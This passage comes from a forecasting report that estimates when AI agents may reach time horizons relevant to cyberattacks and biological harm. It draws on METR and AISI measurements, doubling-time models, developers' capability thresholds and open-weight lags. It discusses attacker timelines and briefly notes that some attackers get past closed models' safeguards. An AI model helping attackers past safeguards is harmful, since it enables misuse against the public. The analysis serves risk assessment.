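| 50% | At least 16 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| 80% | 3 h 06 min | 5.8 | 23 months (February 2028) | 40 months (July 2029) |

METR did the same calculation in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR expected a one-month horizon at 50% between late 2028 and early 2031. Both 50% dates in the table are earlier than that range. They could be earlier still, since 16 hours is a lower bound for Mythos's horizon.

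The choice of target horizon can move the forecast date by more than a year. For example, a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent has to match about ten hackers working for several months. If that means three months, each hacker works about 500 hours and the team works 5,000. With a four-month doubling time, agents would reach a 50% horizon of 500 hours around November 2027 and one of 5,000 hours around December 2028.

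METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests how to choose between them. METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. Ten hackers can presumably divide up much of their work, but some of what each one does depends on what the others have found. The appropriate target is therefore probably between the two figures.

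METR also warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than the people METR timed. Those people were skilled but new to the task, so an employee who knows the system well might need far less time than they did.

### How far to trust the starting point

To measure a horizon, METR pays people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

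chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Fitting this curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent solves nearly every task, very different values of *H* fit the results about equally well. METR therefore considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used for Mythos. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's best estimate for that model was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, uncertainty about the starting point alone could move a forecast by 15 months.

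How long the tasks take humans is uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks, but only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had times measured from people completing them. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring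 philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks help with the 16-hour ceiling. But no single time horizon describes a model that can do a week of programming and can't do a day's work that requires good judgement. To forecast from such a model, a forecaster has to decide which kind of work an attack resembles.

Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

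This does not explain away the recent acceleration, because models crossed most of the easy stretch slowly and the harder stretch after it quickly. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling every 6.3 months. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling every 3.4 months. Even so, Fithian's result is a reason not to assume that the step from 16 hours to 160 will be as hard as the one before it.

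### The constant-failure-rate model

Half of all attempts is a low standard for some purposes and more than enough for others. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert between success rates. He suggested that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has got. Success then falls with length the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon *H* is the half-life:

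chance of success = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *H*)

The longest task an agent can do at success rate *s* is therefore *H* × log₂(1 ÷ *s*), where *H* is the 50% horizon. That is 0.32 of *H* at 80% success and 0.0145 of *H* at 99%.

METR's measurements allow a check. The values for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum user, tdko, in *tdko's shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | – | – | 0.32 |
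| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | 0.19 at most |

All three ratios are well below 0.32, so these models are less reliable on short tasks than the constant rate predicts from their 50% horizons. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

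Mixing easy and hard tasks lowers the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and nine hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 2.5 hours and its 80% horizon about 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The constant-rate model is still a useful rough guide, but it makes high reliability look closer than it is.

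Forecast dates depend on the success rate an attacker needs. Someone who can attack hundreds of shops might accept one success in ten. On Ord's model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do tasks of about 53 hours at that rate. If horizons double every four months, this attacker is roughly seven months ahead of the 50% trend. Someone with only one chance might want 99% reliability. At that rate, the same agent could do only tasks of about 14 minutes, and reaching 16 hours would take six more doublings, or about two years. Given the measured ratios, two years is probably too short. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

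### Whether the doubling time will hold

The UK AI Security Institute tracks the time horizon for cyber tasks separately. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow almost threefold at the older rate and nearly sixfold at the newer one.

Two models then beat both trends. AISI had estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which at 4.7 months each would have taken until August 2027. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks that take more than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had completed five of the six on every attempt.

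AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Six tasks is a very small sample, and AISI has only a handful of human completion times for them. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. The 4.7-month estimate seems fairly solid, since leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also found a doubling time of 4.2 months in METR's software results, or 4.0 months with Mythos included.

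The best-supported doubling time for cyber time horizons is four to five months. Growth may be faster, but so far the evidence for that comes from only two models. Newer evidence doesn't settle which rate is right. Models got further on AISI's simulated network in July, but AISI doesn't use its simulated networks to estimate time horizons. METR's November update supports continued exponential growth in some abilities, which is compatible with either rate.

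AI systems may also speed up their own development. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and reported on 5 November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of major bottlenecks ahead. METR measured improvement with an index of general ability, not a time horizon, but forecasters have found that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a fixed gain in a similar index. If that relationship holds, improving 1.9 times as fast would nearly halve the time horizon's doubling time.

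Faster progress at one company doesn't necessarily mean that the whole field is accelerating. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that much of Anthropic's publicly visible gain came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain.

Small changes in the doubling time accumulate. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes a factor *r* of the time before it, *n* doublings take

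4 × (1 − *r*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *r*) months

At a constant rate, the 5.8 doublings needed to reach a one-month horizon at 80% success would take about 23 months. They would take about 18 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and about 29 if each took 10% more. A forecaster who can't tell which of these is happening should give a range of at least a year.

### Benchmarks and real work

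Naam's more basic objection is that the whole trend describes performance on tests, not real work. He finds an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on research tasks that Google's staff gave to agents, and 16 minutes for OpenAI after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. He calculates that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate the Google horizon 41-fold and the OpenAI horizon 33-fold.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work improves as fast as performance on the tests, it lags by 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam accepts this arithmetic but makes the stronger claim that performance on real work improves much more slowly, so the delay keeps growing.

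OpenAI's figures only partly support that claim. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time must have more than doubled in seven months. That could be slower than METR's recent trend, but the agents were still improving.

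The two readings can both be right, because Naam looks at 80% success and these figures are all below 50%. Suppose that 15% of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file or a misunderstanding, and that the rest follow Ord's model. The agent then reaches 80% success only on tasks shorter than about 0.09 of its half-life, but reaches 50% on tasks up to 0.77 of its half-life. The 80% horizon is therefore about a ninth of the 50% horizon, and it will stay short until someone fixes those other causes of failure. Naam has already adjusted for some of them, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

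For a hacker with many targets, the low success rates are the relevant ones. An attack on one particular power company is more like the work Naam describes, with unfamiliar systems and a task that may be impossible. His figures therefore give more reason to expect delay in targeted attacks than in mass ones.

Neither set of figures is much help in forecasting biological capabilities, and a horizon measured on software can't be used to date when agents will be able to do laboratory work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Performance can vary widely even within a single company, as OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

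### Forecasts that have already come due

In a 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked biology experts and superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe, meaning one that causes more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached certain abilities.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
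|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% a year | 0.38% a year |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on VCT | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI helps 10% of non-experts make a known virus, and helps with planning and acquisition | 2.3% | 3% |

Most of the experts thought AI would not match such a team until after 2030. Judging by its VCT score, OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, at least five years earlier than they predicted. Part of their error was underestimating what AI could already do, because no one had reported for over a year that a model had outperformed the median virologist.

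The experts' estimate of the yearly risk may now be lower than 1.5%. Those who expected the ability to arrive in the 2030s probably imagined it arriving alongside other advances, such as agents that can run experiments. If it arrives early and alone, it may add less risk than they had in mind. The fivefold increase is also only the experts' opinion, as the superforecasters raised their estimate much less.

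The third row describes practical help, which is closer to what an attacker would need. The randomised trial with mid-2025 models did not come close to showing that models provide such help, and far fewer novices finished than forecasters had expected. Specialists underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how well people using them would do in a laboratory. An expert who made both mistakes would have predicted too late a date for models having biological knowledge and too early a date for people succeeding in the laboratory with their help.

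Forecasts of time horizons have also missed. AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, projected a time horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of that year. After GPT-5 managed 25 minutes in August, tdko called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model would do eight times as well by December. METR's published results show no model that did, but Mythos Preview reached about three hours in March 2026, so AI 2027's curve was off by months rather than years.

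Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting for years, underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, her median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with only a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A month later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Starting from 16 hours in March, even a seven-month doubling time would bring the horizon to 39 hours by December.

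| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI matches a top virology team after 2030 (experts, FRI) | Apparently April 2025 |
| 27% of novices with AI complete the trial's core tasks (median forecast) | 5.2% |
| 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025 (AI 2027) | About three hours in March 2026 |
| 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra) | At least 16 hours by March 2026 |

Four forecasts are too few to calculate a correction from, and people remember the surprising ones. Still, the forecasts that experts based on general judgement about AI and biology were off by five years or by a factor of five, while the two that started from a measured trend were much closer.

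### The order in which companies declared thresholds

Developers' capability thresholds offer another kind of date, since a company has to decide at each release whether its model has crossed one.

| Date | Declaration | What the level means | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Substantial help for someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon | Precaution |
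| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Precaution |
| September 2026 | OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at Critical in cyber | Can find and exploit serious flaws in many hardened systems, or attack hardened targets from a high-level goal | Declared reached |
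| September 2026 | Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2 | CB-1: help with known weapons. CB-2: in effect replaces the rare experts needed for new ones | Judgement, with some uncertainty |

A precautionary label means that the company could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, as Anthropic said of Opus 4. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High. The dates of these labels therefore show when tests could no longer rule out the capability, which may be well before anyone could have used the model to cause such harm. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it placed the model at that level.

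OpenAI reached the High level in biology about seven months before it did in cyber, as the 2025 judgement would suggest, but the two levels are defined by different abilities. A model can be High in biology by giving advice, whereas High in cyber involves automating attacks or the search for usable flaws. On this report's scale, this compares an adviser with an operator, the same mismatch that weakened the original judgement.

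One developer has declared that Astra reached Critical, the developer's highest cyber level, and Anthropic has judged that its own model has not reached CB-2, Anthropic's higher biological level. Anthropic's decision points towards a reversal of the earlier order, with cyber ahead of biology, but it concerns a different company's model and a different definition. The Critical label doesn't establish a reversal either, because it doesn't cover Astra's level in biology.

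If AI reaches the higher threshold later in biology than in cyber, the definitions partly explain why. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. An agent that can only use a computer can't meet the second condition, however long its time horizon.

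The Critical label for cyber may not mean that Astra can carry out a whole attack on a well-defended company. Irregular found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI may have based the label on Astra's ability to discover flaws, which is enough by itself for a Critical rating.

### From a capability to a risk

Even a perfect forecast of when models will gain an ability would not give the date of an attack, because attackers need access to a model and the strongest ones are not public. METR attributes Anthropic's acceleration largely to internal models, one of which finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased in November. Public test results can therefore lag behind a company's internal models, and attackers usually get access later than the company's staff.

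Open-weight models limit that wait. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months between the best closed and open models on cyber tasks through most of 2025, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed to four to seven months. If closed models reach a one-month time horizon at an 80% success rate between February 2028 and July 2029, open models would follow between June 2028 and February 2030 at the narrower gap. The lag can differ between skills, as Kimi K3's uneven results showed.

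After that, attackers adopt new tools very quickly, at least in cybercrime, as the rapid spread of ARTEX showed. The open-weight lag is therefore probably the longest remaining delay for attackers, though those who can get past a closed model's safeguards don't have to wait for an open model.

Defenders can push the date back by making attacks harder. Suppose the human work needed to break into a particular company doubles every *D* months as its defences improve. The agent then has to catch a moving target, which takes

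log₂(*H*₁ ÷ *H*₀) ÷ (1 ÷ *d* − 1 ÷ *D*) months

If an agent's time horizon doubles every four months, an agent at 16 hours would need 13.5 months to match a fixed target of 167 hours. If the target doubles every year, the agent needs about 20 months. If defences improve as fast as agents do, it never reaches the target. The yearly doubling is an invented figure. For a small waterworks that rarely updates its systems, the target barely moves. A single forecast for "serious cyberattack" therefore hides a wide range of dates, from early ones for neglected systems to much later ones for well-run banks.

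In biology, most of the delay comes from laboratory work. Once the capability exists, the yearly probability of a catastrophe rises from 0.3% to 1.5% by the FRI experts' estimates, which raises the chance of one within five years from about 1.5% to 7%. Five years without a catastrophe would still be by far the most likely outcome, so the absence of an attack soon after a model crosses a threshold is almost no evidence that the experts overestimated the risk.
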